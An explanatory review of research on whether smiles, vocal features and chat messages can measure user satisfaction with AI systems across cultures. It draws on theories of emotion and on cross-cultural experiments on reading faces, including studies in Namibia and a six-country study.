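# Cross-cultural validity of affect signals used to judge user satisfaction with AI

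## What affect signals are and how they come to stand for satisfaction

An affect signal is anything observable in a person's face, voice or writing that others take as evidence of what the person feels, such as a smile, a raised voice, a thank-you or a swear word. Developers of AI systems use these signals to estimate whether a user is satisfied because the signals arise during the conversation and nobody has to fill in a form. Cross-cultural validity is the extent to which such an estimate holds equally well for users from different cultures. If people in one country smile at a helpful answer and people in another carry on with their work, a system that counts smiles will score the same answer differently in the two countries.

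Affect signals are appealing partly because questionnaires have faults of their own. In *Beyond Words*, a study of voice assistants, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that people fill in questionnaires from memory, forget short episodes of frustration and soften their criticism out of politeness. A signal recorded during the interaction might avoid these problems, but that depends on how closely satisfaction, feeling and expression are related.

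### Affect and satisfaction

Psychologists use "affect" as a general term for feeling. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, apply it to every state that feels good or bad, including plain pleasure and displeasure, moods such as irritability, and emotions such as anger. Two dimensions, valence and arousal, describe much of how these states differ. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Excitement and calm are pleasant states with high and low arousal respectively, and distress and sluggishness are their unpleasant counterparts. The words "happy", "content" and "satisfied" are at the pleasant end of the valence scale and somewhere in the middle for arousal.

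"Satisfied" therefore refers to a feeling in this literature, whereas in the evaluation of AI systems satisfaction is the user's judgement that the system met their needs. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, warn against equating satisfaction with positive sentiment, because it depends on the user's needs, goals and preferences. They also define dissatisfaction as an affective reaction to a reply that falls short of those needs, goals and preferences, which is reasonable, since failing to get help usually feels bad.

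Affect does not always match satisfaction. A nurse who asks a chatbot to convert a dose, gets the right figure and closes the window is satisfied but feels almost nothing, or at most the contentment that *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* classes as pleasant and low in arousal. A student who asks for a summary of a novel and gets a plot with a dragon that isn't in the book may laugh out loud and send it to a friend, but still doesn't have the summary they needed.

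Measurements show a milder version of the same gap. Ma and colleagues had 49 people talk to three versions of a voice assistant. Version A was warm and quick, version B was flat and slow, with noise on the line, and version C was irritable, even slower and prone to dropouts. People rated their mood at 5.22 out of 7 after A, 3.84 after B and 3.82 after C. Mood ratings distinguished the good assistant from the two bad ones, but not the bad ones from each other. Yet most users preferred B to C, with 35 of the 49 ranking C last and only 11 ranking B last. Average satisfaction was 2.29 for B and 1.73 for C.

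### Face, voice and text

Affect signals reach a computer through three channels. For the face, researchers use a coding system that breaks expressions into action units, each a single visible muscle movement. Action unit 12 pulls the lip corners and action unit 6 raises the cheeks. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, gives this pair as the conventional cue for happiness. A smile with both units is called a "Duchenne" smile, but many polite smiles lack the raised cheeks.

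Vocal affect signals are features of how someone speaks, such as pitch, loudness, pauses and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on such features, and it sorted recordings into good, neutral and bad experiences with 76% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The strongest correlation between any single feature and satisfaction was about −0.25, and none stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. People also spoke for a smaller share of the time in bad sessions, so the classifier may have partly detected broken conversations as well as displeased speakers. All 49 participants were native English speakers living in English-speaking countries, and Ma and colleagues call for cross-cultural tests.

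Text is the easiest signal to collect, since every chatbot already stores it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sorts software developers' messages to an AI assistant into satisfied, unsatisfied and impossible to judge. A "thanks!" counts as satisfied, and so does a smooth move to the next step. An apology in the assistant's next reply counts as unsatisfied, so the user's label depends partly on how readily the assistant apologises. A new error message pasted in without comment is labelled impossible to judge. Dissatisfied users often show just as little emotion. In one conversation that Saito and colleagues reproduce, a dissatisfied user's whole reaction to a draft was the word "shorter".

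### From a smile to a score

Suppose a man making soup for eight asks a kitchen display with a camera how much salt to add, and it shows "four cups". He smiles, picks up a teaspoon instead and carries on cooking, and the company counts the session as a success. The company has inferred his satisfaction through a chain of steps: he is satisfied or not, he feels something, he shows some of it, a camera records it, a classifier labels the recording, and the label becomes a score.

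In his case the chain breaks at the first step, because the answer was useless but it amused him, and amusement is pleasant. The score would be wrong even if every later step worked perfectly. His good mood might also have come from something unrelated to the display, such as the smell of the soup.

An annoyed user may also smile. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 graduate students at MIT to test a web form designed to frustrate them. It rejected entries, displayed a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes, and ended in nearly unsolvable picture puzzles. Close to 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, although they were alone in the room and reported significant frustration afterwards. When 15 other people acted out frustration on request, close to 90% did not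 smile. The sample is small and comes from one university, and the researchers could not tell whether the students smiled out of politeness or to cope. If they were being polite, they were following a display rule, a learned norm about when to show, hide or exaggerate a feeling, and these norms differ between cultures.

People may also show nothing. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people talking with a robot that made deliberate mistakes. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to report whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one in 27% of exchanges. A model that tried to detect these reports from participants' faces scored 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The same design scored 0.78 on clips of exaggerated confusion, so it could detect expressions when they were present. Seventeen human raters, who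 watched 20 of the exchanges without sound, were right 56% of the time and showed no agreement with one another. Janssens and colleagues concede that the button may have made facial reactions unnecessary. Still, their result is consistent with a meta-analysis of 76 studies, cited in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, in which the expected facial configuration appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes.

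A camera poses a different problem because it records a face but not what the face is reacting to. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks. People smiled at 60% of its errors, and in 62% of visits they smiled at times other than errors. These rates can't be compared directly, since one is a share of errors and the other a share of visits, but smiles were common in both cases. Companions, passers-by and phones prompted smiles, as did the robot. Reactions to an error came 19 seconds after it on average, though the delay varied enormously. In a chat, a 19-second delay could cause a smile to be matched to the wrong reply.

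Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. In the standard collections of faces, the labels are based on agreement among observers. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* objects that a face then counts as angry if most people call it angry, whatever the person felt. Many of the examples are also posed. When Hoque and colleagues tried five classifiers on three states (frustration, delight and neutral), average accuracy fell from 82% on acted clips to 42% on real reactions. Software can also misread concentration. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), it often returned "sad" or "disgust" for people who were trying to understand a question or thinking of an answer.

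However, some evidence suggests that software can sometimes tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones. When Hoque and colleagues studied how smiles unfold over time, their best classifier distinguished the two with 92% accuracy, compared with 69% for human labellers. But the test had only 34 clips, and the delighted smiles lasted nearly twice as long on average as the frustrated ones, so clip length may have helped the classifier.

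Last, someone has to decide that "happy" will count as "satisfied", and how to count people who gave no sign at all. For actions such as copying a chatbot's answer, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the user's true preference from whether the user acts on it, and treats a recorded copy as the result of both. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have disliked it, or liked it and moved on. The absence of a smile is ambiguous in the same way, so counting it as dissatisfaction would misclassify satisfied people who show little emotion.

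### Uses of the score

Companies can average the score into a product metric, which they follow over time or compare between versions and markets. *Reading Between the Lines* is an example of this kind of work. Errors in the score then mislead the people who read the metric.

An assistant can also use the score to adjust its replies during the conversation. *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant, does this with affect it infers from speech and facial expressions. Ten people tested the version with a camera. Before each recording, the screen told them which emotion to express, so the test shows how the system handles posed expressions. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant could simplify its answers when the user's voice sounds tense.

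Researchers also use affect signals to evaluate AI systems. Saito and colleagues describe recent studies that estimate emotion or satisfaction from what users write and grade the system's replies accordingly. These grades can determine which of two models looks better.

The most consequential use of affect signals is as a reward, the number that an AI system is trained to increase. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to predict the points from the viewers' faces and head movements, and the predictions then helped to improve the taxi's driving. This design doesn't label emotions, which is sensible because a smile can mean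 satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, as Cui and colleagues note. Culture still matters, though, because the network learns how its particular viewers react. A mistake in the reward also changes the system itself, so a kitchen assistant rewarded for smiles could learn to repeat a bad suggestion, such as four cups of salt, because users smiled at it.

### What "culture" means in these studies

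Gallant and colleagues review theories that treat culture as learned values, beliefs, norms, language and customs. Few studies measure any of these. Most instead sort participants by nationality, language or ethnicity, and use the category as a proxy for what its members have presumably learned.

Some studies in the review used broad categories. One set of papers on Olympic athletes put Australia, Greece and Israel into a group named "North America–Western Europe", and Algeria, Brazil and Ukraine into "all others". Other studies found differences within a single country, which nationality would not predict. Children from the French Riviera were better than children from Paris at producing expressions on request. When they relived a happy memory, Hmong Americans showed smiles without raised cheeks less often than European Americans did.

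Grouping people by ethnicity is also risky. One study compared three-year-old girls in four groups: European American, Chinese American, Chinese in China, and Chinese girls adopted by American families. The adopted girls produced more expressions of disgust than the girls in China. Sorting by ancestry would have put those two groups together, while sorting by country of residence would have merged the adopted girls with the other two American groups. International students raise a related problem, because living abroad may quickly change how well people recognise expressions. A result for "East Asians" or "Americans" averages over all such differences, so it may describe a particular user poorly.

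### Meaning and frequency

The research addresses whether a signal means the same thing everywhere and whether people everywhere show it equally often. These questions can have different answers.

Suppose that satisfied users smile more than dissatisfied ones in two countries, but that everyone in one country smiles half as much. A count of smiles will make the product look worse in that country, even though a smile means the same thing in both. Or suppose that users in both countries smile in 30% of sessions, but mostly at good answers in one country and mostly at embarrassing failures in the other. The smiles then mean different things, even though the counts are the same. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know how often the signal appears in each country when users are satisfied (the hit rate) and when they are not (the false-alarm rate).

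Much of the famous evidence cannot show what people feel when they make an expression. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) distinguishes what people show when they feel something, whether observers correctly infer the feeling, and how observers respond to the look of a face regardless of the feeling behind it. Culture may affect all three. Experiments with posed faces test only how observers respond, because there is no underlying feeling to infer. If Japanese and American observers agree that a posed photograph shows happiness, that helps make labels consistent, but it doesn't show what people in either country feel when they smile at a kitchen display.

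## What theories of emotion predict about culture

Suppose an AI product has users in two countries who are equally satisfied with it. In the first country, 40% of satisfied users smile during a session, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones. Five theories of emotion give different predictions for the second country, and each would call for a different correction to the satisfaction score. (These percentages, and those for the second country below, are imaginary.)

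### Shared expressions and learned rules

Basic emotion theory builds on Charles Darwin's view that facial expressions are innate. In the psychologist Paul Ekman's famous version, all humans share a small set of emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), each with its own triggers, bodily changes and facial expression. *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity* (2026) calls Ekman's research the foundation of automated emotion recognition, so a company that buys such software is often relying on his theory too.

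Ekman accepted that cultures differ in what emotions people show, and attributed the differences to display rules, which David Matsumoto later studied in many countries. In an early experiment that illustrates the idea, Wallace Friesen had 50 Japanese and American students watch stressful films. As Gallant and colleagues summarise the results, both groups made a similar range of expressions, but they differed in how often they made them when someone else was in the room. In front of a high-status experimenter, the Japanese students covered their feelings with smiles, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before.

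On this theory, a smile of pleasure means the same thing everywhere, but people may differ in how often they show it. If people in the second country hold back, perhaps 20% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones will smile. That is half as many smiles as in the first country, but smiling is still four times as common among satisfied users. A company that knew the size of the difference could correct for it by doubling the count.

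Masking causes a much worse error. If the second country's rule is to smile when annoyed, satisfied and annoyed users might smile at rates of 40% and 35%, and a smile would then be almost no evidence of satisfaction. The theory therefore predicts that doubling or halving the count of smiles can correct the error under one kind of display rule, but not under masking.

### Expressions with an accent

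Hillary Anger Elfenbein's dialect theory also starts from expressions that all humans share, but adds that the movements themselves vary between cultures, much as pronunciation varies among speakers of one language. People read their own dialect best, which would explain the in-group advantage. Gallant and colleagues asked 30 university students from Quebec and Gabon to pose expressions to fit short scenarios, then coded their muscle movements. They report many differences between the two groups for some emotions. However, a pose shows how someone thinks an expression should look, and spontaneous expressions may differ less or in other ways.

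For example, cultures vary in whether people usually smile with the mouth open or closed. Software trained on open-mouthed smiles could miss many closed ones. Users in the second country might then smile at the original rates of 40% and 10% while the software registers only 24% and 6%.

A rule of restraint would produce figures just like those, so the company couldn't use the software's output to tell the two apart. It could ask local people to watch the recordings. If they see smiles that the software misses, the company should retrain the software on local faces. If they also see few smiles, restraint is the more likely explanation.

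### Many emotions with blurred borders

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner think six emotions are far too few. In *Semantic Space Theory* (2021), they propose measuring how many distinct kinds of response people have, which concepts describe them best, and whether the kinds have sharp borders or shade into one another. They had earlier found 27 kinds of reported feeling, connected by continuous gradients (reviewed in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

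To compare cultures, researchers show people in each the same videos and have them rate their feelings on the same list of emotions. They put one culture's average ratings in a table X and the other's in a table Y, with a row for each video and a column for each emotion. An algorithm then looks for the set of weights α, of fixed total size, that maximises

Cov(Xα, Yα).

The analysis searches for a blend of emotions whose score varies from video to video in the same way in both cultures, then for another at right angles to the first, and so on. A blend counts only if it also holds for participants left out of the calculation.

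Like basic emotion theory, semantic space theory predicts that expressions have similar meanings across cultures but different intensities. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for Japan compared with North America and Europe. It also reports that average expressions reveal average feelings much better than one person's face reveals that person's feeling. This suggests that a monthly average satisfaction score could be informative once the company has corrected for intensity, while a reward based on one user's reaction to one reply would be very noisy.

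### Emotions made in the moment

Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that each emotion has its own expression. Her theory of constructed emotion builds on James Russell's account of affect in terms of valence and arousal. On Barrett's view, the brain constructs an emotion from bodily feeling, past experience and the present situation, using concepts that people learn from their culture. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes emotion categories as "populations of variable, situated instances". On this view, someone may be angry while scowling, laughing or sitting still.

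Barrett's group tested this with photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues coded the actors' facial movements and compared them with volunteers' ratings of the scenarios on 13 emotions. The Next Web's *Why emotion recognition AI can't reveal how we feel* reports that the actors used different movements for the same emotion, and that similar poses didn't reliably go with the same emotion. However, actors may value originality more than most people do.

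If the theory is right, the second country's figures could reverse. For example, 20% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones might smile, because people there often smile when something goes awkwardly wrong. The figures could also change within a country, between a joke and a tax form, so a single correction for each country would fail. Barrett suggested in the Financial Times (2017) that a robot could probably learn one person's facial movements in context over a long time, but that generalising across cultures is far harder. She pointed out that some people shake their heads to mean "yes".

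Barrett's theory predicts that the relation between smiling and users' own satisfaction ratings varies across countries or situations. A strong, stable relation everywhere would count against the theory. A weak and highly variable relation would be harder to interpret, since semantic space theory also allows for large differences between individuals.

Some researchers hope to reconcile Ekman's basic emotion theory with Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, suggested that Ekman's theory explains bodily states and Barrett's explains feelings. Barrett and 15 co-authors responded in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), pointedly subtitled "More Than a Feeling". Even if the compromise worked, a company would still need to know whether a user's face reflects the bodily state, the feeling or neither.

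### Expressions as messages

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli regard expressions as signals that influence other people, not as readouts of emotion. A smile may invite someone to carry on, and a scowl may warn them to stop, whatever the person smiling or scowling feels. On this view, the Japanese students in Friesen's experiment smiled because they now had someone to smile at, and weren't hiding their real expressions behind false ones.

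If Fridlund and Crivelli are right, how often users smile would depend on who is watching and what the users want from them. Users might smile often at a talking character on a screen and hardly ever at a text box, even if both give the same answer. Culture would matter because people learn from it whom to reassure, thank or rebuke, and how. To test this, researchers could keep the answer constant and vary the audience. If the smile rate changes while users' satisfaction ratings don't, that would support Fridlund and Crivelli's view.

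Their account also extends most easily to text. People type "thanks!" deliberately, so a thank-you to a chatbot is a message even if it is also sincere. If people in one country thank chatbots more often, they may have different manners rather than be more satisfied.

### Alone with a chatbot

Most display rules govern how people express emotion around others. Basic emotion theory therefore predicts that cultural differences in expression will shrink when someone uses a chatbot alone at home and return when the same person uses it in a shared office. If so, developers would find it easier to interpret expressions across cultures when users are alone.

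Emotional dialects should persist better when people are alone, because an accent is a habit of movement that doesn't depend on having a listener. Constructed emotion theory is less reassuring for developers, because being alone is another situation that can change what a movement means. A model trained on conversations between people might misread someone frowning at a laptop.

Fridlund and Crivelli would expect few expressions from a user who is alone, unless the user treats the chatbot as company or imagines a person behind it. If people in one country do this more than people in another, they will smile and say thank you more often without being any more satisfied.

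If the MIT students who smiled at a frustrating web form while alone were smiling politely, basic emotion theory has trouble explaining their smiles, because there was nobody to be polite to. Ekman could reply that politeness had become automatic. Fridlund could say that the students were smiling at the experimenters they imagined behind the form. Fridlund's explanation is plausible, but it could account for almost any solitary smile, so a fair test of his theory would have to establish beforehand whether people feel that they have an audience.

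The comparison with Japan by Cowen and colleagues can't settle the matter. Participants recorded themselves by webcam, and after some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions, the researchers added an instruction to "Use your face expressively" and to react so that others would understand. The participants therefore had an audience in mind, even if nobody else was in the room, and we don't know how much they would have shown without one.

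### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

Both sides have turned to machine learning for evidence. One study that Lindquist et al. (2022) cite among the research supporting universal emotions used it to classify expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) presents the internal representations of AI models as "compelling support" for semantic space theory.

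In late 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such studies have not settled the dispute. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, they examined machine-learning research from both camps and concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers gave them. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes the same conclusion.

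Their point is easiest to see in a classifier trained on labelled faces. The developers choose which emotions people may use as labels, then test the software on new faces labelled from the same list, so neither training nor testing can reveal that the list is wrong. In 2005, according to Northeastern Global News, one program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Those figures add up to 100%, leaving no share for any emotion outside the developers' list.

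Labels can also be wrong about what an expression means. If observers label every scowl as anger, software that does the same will be scored as accurate, even though people in Western studies scowl in only 35% of cases of anger, according to InternetUA. If Californian labellers mark every smiling user in Jakarta as satisfied, software can match their labels without detecting whether those users are satisfied.

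According to *Labels and Emotions*, this psychology and machine learning fit together closely because both rely on facial images and emotion labels. Barrett's group had already questioned the labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers that learn from emotion labels with methods that group the data without them. Westlin and colleagues later reanalysed a study that had linked brain patterns to average ratings of 34 emotions. When they made fewer assumptions about the structure of the data, they didn't find the original links but did find large differences between individuals.

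That result also deserves some caution, because Westlin and colleagues expected the variation they found, and because a method that assumes very little can miss a real pattern in noisy data. Their advice to support a hypothesis with several methods sensibly applies to their own hypothesis too.

The best reply to Barrett is that labels can restrict what a model finds but can't create a pattern in people's faces. If people's reports of their own feelings had nothing to do with their expressions, a model couldn't learn to predict new people's reports from their expressions. Cowen and colleagues used such reports instead of onlookers' labels. They offered participants 34 emotions and found 21 dimensions that held across English and Japanese, so the analysis evidently didn't just reproduce the original list. They could predict 12 of the 21 dimensions from expressions.

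*Beyond Valence and Arousal* reports that valence and arousal explained more than 80% of the variation in people's own emotion ratings, but only 13% of the variation in the output of a classifier that worked from measurements of the face. The classifier had apparently picked up something more specific than pleasantness and activation, which counts against the view that the face shows nothing else.

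This reply rebuts the claim that models find only what researchers put in, but it doesn't show that the researchers chose the right categories. A feeling familiar in Japan but missing from the list of 34 could not have appeared in the results, and an algorithm designed to find shared blends will not describe one that exists in a single culture. Barrett and Lida therefore group Cowen and Keltner with Ekman, as researchers who assume a universal set of emotion categories and then look for the features of each.

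A company that judges satisfaction from smiles needs to know how well a smile predicts users' own satisfaction ratings in each country. It can leave the part of this debate about whether happiness is a natural category to psychologists. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, notes that the correlation between situations and expressions is above zero and below perfect, which refutes only the extreme version of each side. The strength of that correlation, and whether it varies by country, matter much more for a satisfaction score.

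According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues propose that researchers test the same varied data under different theories and take voice, words and context into account. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* describes a step in this direction. Twelve research groups modelled the same recordings to see whether the choice of method changes the conclusions. The 30 volunteers all came from one institute in Germany, so the exercise couldn't compare cultures. A comparable test for satisfaction would need users in several countries to rate the same answers, some alone and some in company, while local viewers and software both judged their faces.

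## Experiments on how people in different cultures read faces and voices

Most of the evidence on emotion and culture comes from judgement experiments, in which researchers show people in several cultures the same photographs, or play them the same sounds, and compare their interpretations. The participants' task is much like labelling recordings for a classifier, so their disagreements indicate how far a company can trust labellers from one country to judge the emotions of users in another.

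### How a list of answers raises agreement

In the 1960s, Ekman took photographs of posed expressions to New Guinea and showed them to people with little exposure to the West. He told them short stories, rather than giving them a written list of emotions, and asked which of two or three photographs matched each story. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues quote one story in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014): "He is looking at something which smells bad." People picked the expected face more often than they would have by guessing, and Ekman concluded that people everywhere recognise the same emotions.

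In a well-known 1994 critique of this kind of research, James Russell objected, among other things, to forced choice, in which participants must pick from answers that the experimenter supplies. Suppose 100 people look at a photograph of a scowling man. In their own words, 40 call him angry, 30 call him frustrated, 20 think he is concentrating and 10 think the sun is in his eyes. If they must instead choose from "angry", "afraid", "disgusted", "happy", "sad" and "surprised", most of those who saw frustration will pick "angry", and so will many of those who saw concentration, because nothing else on the list comes closer. Agreement that he is angry could double to 80% without anyone seeing the face differently.

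A short list also lets people succeed by elimination. Suppose someone who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones is given a sad story and photographs of a sad, an angry and a smiling face. This person will rule out the smile and be right half the time, compared with a third for guessing. A score above chance could therefore mean that people recognise sadness, or only that they recognise unpleasantness.

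Guessing by elimination raises agreement most for smiles, because only one of the standard six emotions is clearly pleasant. A participant who can recognise pleasantness will match every smile to "happy". High agreement about smiles therefore doesn't show that people can tell a satisfied smile from an amused one, a distinction a satisfaction score would need.

Gendron and colleagues count six earlier experiments that compared Westerners with people who had little contact with the West. Strong agreement appeared in the four experiments that supplied a story or an emotion word, but not in the two that let people from isolated communities respond more freely.

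### Sorting faces in Namibia

Gendron and colleagues directly tested how hearing emotion words affects the way people sort faces. They worked with the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia whose language has translations for all the emotion words used, and with visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each person received 36 photographs of six people posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face, and sorted them into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same thing. Half the participants heard the six words before and during the task, and the other half heard none.

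Without the words, the Americans made separate piles of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed up the sad and disgusted faces. The Himba kept the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. On a measure of how consistently people grouped faces with the same pose, the Americans scored 67% and the Himba 50%.

When given emotion words, the Americans sorted the faces into piles that matched the six poses. The Himba still made only two clean piles, one of smiles and one of wide eyes. Across both groups, consistency rose from 54% to 59% with the words, an increase that fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between the Himba and the Americans than of an effect of emotion words.

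The most useful result may be that Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words when naming their piles, while the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something. A Himba labeller might write "laughing" where an American would write "amused", and "laughing" is the safer label because it doesn't assume what the user felt.

*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports similar results from northern Tanzania, where two studies found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces.

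When people sort faces into a clean pile, this shows only that they see the faces as alike. They may still take them to mean something unexpected, as Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Medical Xpress' *Field study suggests human facial expressions are not universal* (2016) reports that islanders, unlike most other people, read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat. A sorting task could have missed this difference, because the islanders could have sorted those faces as neatly as the Bostonians did.

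### Faces built from random movements

All these experiments began with Western ideas of what each emotion looks like. Rachael Jack and colleagues (2012) avoided this by having a computer animate faces with random combinations of movements. Western and East Asian viewers said which emotion, if any, each face showed and how strongly. The movements that recur when a viewer answers "angry" reveal what that viewer expects anger to look like.

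MindBlog's *Universality of facial expressions of emotion challenged* (2012) reprints the main results. The Western viewers shared a distinct set of movements for each of the six basic emotions, and the East Asian viewers did not. The East Asians also judged the strength of an emotion largely from how the eyes moved.

Jack and colleagues claimed to have refuted universality. A blogger at Discover accepted that the data showed "some surprising cultural differences" but objected to the "overblown rhetoric". The blogger has a point, because if East Asian viewers' expectations for the six emotions overlap, those six categories may suit them poorly, and the two groups could still have much in common. The method also measures only viewers' expectations, since the animated faces did not show anyone's real feelings.

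### Judging one's own group

Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 97 studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). People recognised emotions across cultures more often than chance would predict, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, as measured by living in the same nation, physical proximity and telephone communication. Members of majorities were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. A company whose labellers all come from the majority should therefore expect its labels to be least accurate for minority users.

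The size of the in-group advantage is hard to measure because groups can also differ in how well they judge expressions and in how easy their own expressions are to read. Suppose judges from country A identify 70% of expressions from A and 75% of expressions from B, while judges from country B identify 60% of those from A and 65% of those from B. A's judges beat B's judges by ten percentage points on A's expressions, but they do so on B's expressions too. On average, people score 67.5% on their own group's expressions and 67.5% on the other group's, so the in-group advantage is zero.

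*Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* studied about 1,500 Dutch and Chinese judges. Each judge saw Dutch expressions, Chinese expressions, or both, so the study covered every combination of judge and expresser nationality. The Dutch judges did better than the Chinese judges, and both groups found posed Chinese expressions slightly easier than posed Dutch ones. The researchers had expected an in-group advantage but found none with either posed or spontaneous expressions.

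A result from one pair of countries can't overturn a meta-analysis of 97 studies, but it does suggest that the advantage varies and that a company couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. According to EASP's *Meta-analysis on emotion recognition from facial expressions* (2024), researchers were collecting unpublished results that year for a new meta-analysis of faces. Unpublished results matter because studies that find no advantage may be less likely to be published.

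Group membership can also affect how strong an emotion seems. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* describes a meta-analysis in which people rated expressions from their own group as more intense. In an earlier study it cites, Americans gave higher intensity ratings than Japanese participants for every emotion except disgust. If a product counts only users who look "very pleased", the labellers' nationality could change the count even when they all agree that the users look pleased.

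### Six countries and 48 words

The largest experiment on faces replaced both the standard poses and the short list of labels. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues started with 4,659 varied images, including reactions to films and faces found through web searches. They recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. For each image, participants copied the expression in front of a webcam, described what the person seemed to feel by choosing from 48 terms for emotions and mental states, and rated each chosen term from 0 to 100. This produced 423,193 mimicked expressions, or about 15 per image in each country. Another 7,957 people then rated mimicked expressions from their own country.

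People viewing ordinary photographs may respond to someone's age, sex or surroundings as well as to the expression. To avoid this problem, the experiment had people of many different appearances copy each expression. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from each copy the average ratings that the expression had received in each country. Because the copiers' appearance was unrelated to which image they had been given, only the facial movements could improve the network's predictions.

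The network made 288 predictions for each face, 48 for each of the six countries. It had no information about which words were translations of each other, so it could have predicted joy for a face in one country and sadness for the same face in another.

Brooks and colleagues then looked for blends of emotions that the countries shared. They extended Cowen and colleagues' two-culture method by summing the covariance over every pair of countries. People's ratings of the original images gave 31 shared dimensions, but clothes and backgrounds could have contributed to those. The researchers found 28 dimensions using only what the network could predict from facial movements, each with a reliable meaning in at least one country.

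They report strong evidence of universality for 21 of the 28. For 12 of these, including joy, anger, boredom and concentration, people in all six countries used the closest translations of the same word. Another four were near matches. The remaining five, including calmness, confusion and disappointment, followed the same pattern everywhere but weren't statistically significant in Ethiopia. Only 149 Ethiopians took part in the copying, so this may reflect a lack of data more than a cultural difference.

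Satisfaction was among the near matches. People in some countries associated one expression most strongly with "satisfaction" and people in others with "contentment", which is an encouraging result for labelling satisfied-looking faces in several countries. A second expression suggested calmness and satisfaction in most countries, but "realization" in Ethiopia. An Ethiopian labeller might think that a user making this expression had just understood something, but the user could have realized either that the answer was right or that it was nonsense.

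Across all 28 dimensions, the average pattern accounted for 63% of the variation in what the expressions meant in each country. The other 37% combines real cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the study can't separate.

The study measures what expressions convey to others. Its participants copied faces, and nobody asked the people in the original images what they had felt. Brooks and colleagues say this, although they also write of what expressions mean "to the people making them", referring to the participants who copied the faces. An expression that looks satisfied in six countries could be a sign of politeness in all of them.

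Their results seem to conflict with those from Namibia, but the two experiments asked different questions. Gendron and colleagues wanted to know whether people with little exposure to the West would divide faces into six emotions of their own accord. Brooks and colleagues recruited people with webcams, mostly online, gave them a list of words and tested whether they used it alike. Three of the six countries did the task in English. All of this makes the study a weak test of human nature, but people with webcams are also the people whose faces an AI product is likely to see. For a satisfaction score, it is the more relevant experiment. (Brooks works for Hume AI, a company that develops AI to interpret emotional expression, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.)

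### Reading a smile from the eyes or the mouth

People who agree that a face is smiling may have looked at different parts of it. *Eyes Are Windows to the Chinese Soul* (Mai, Ge and colleagues, 2011) reviews experiments in which Japanese participants gave more weight to the eyes and Americans to the mouth, both in emoticons and in edited photographs. Emoticons from the two cultures differ in the same way, as the Western :) has dots for eyes and a curved mouth, while the Japanese (^_^) has curved eyes and a flat mouth. One proposed explanation is that people who grow up around restrained expressions learn to distrust the mouth because it is easier to control than the eyes.

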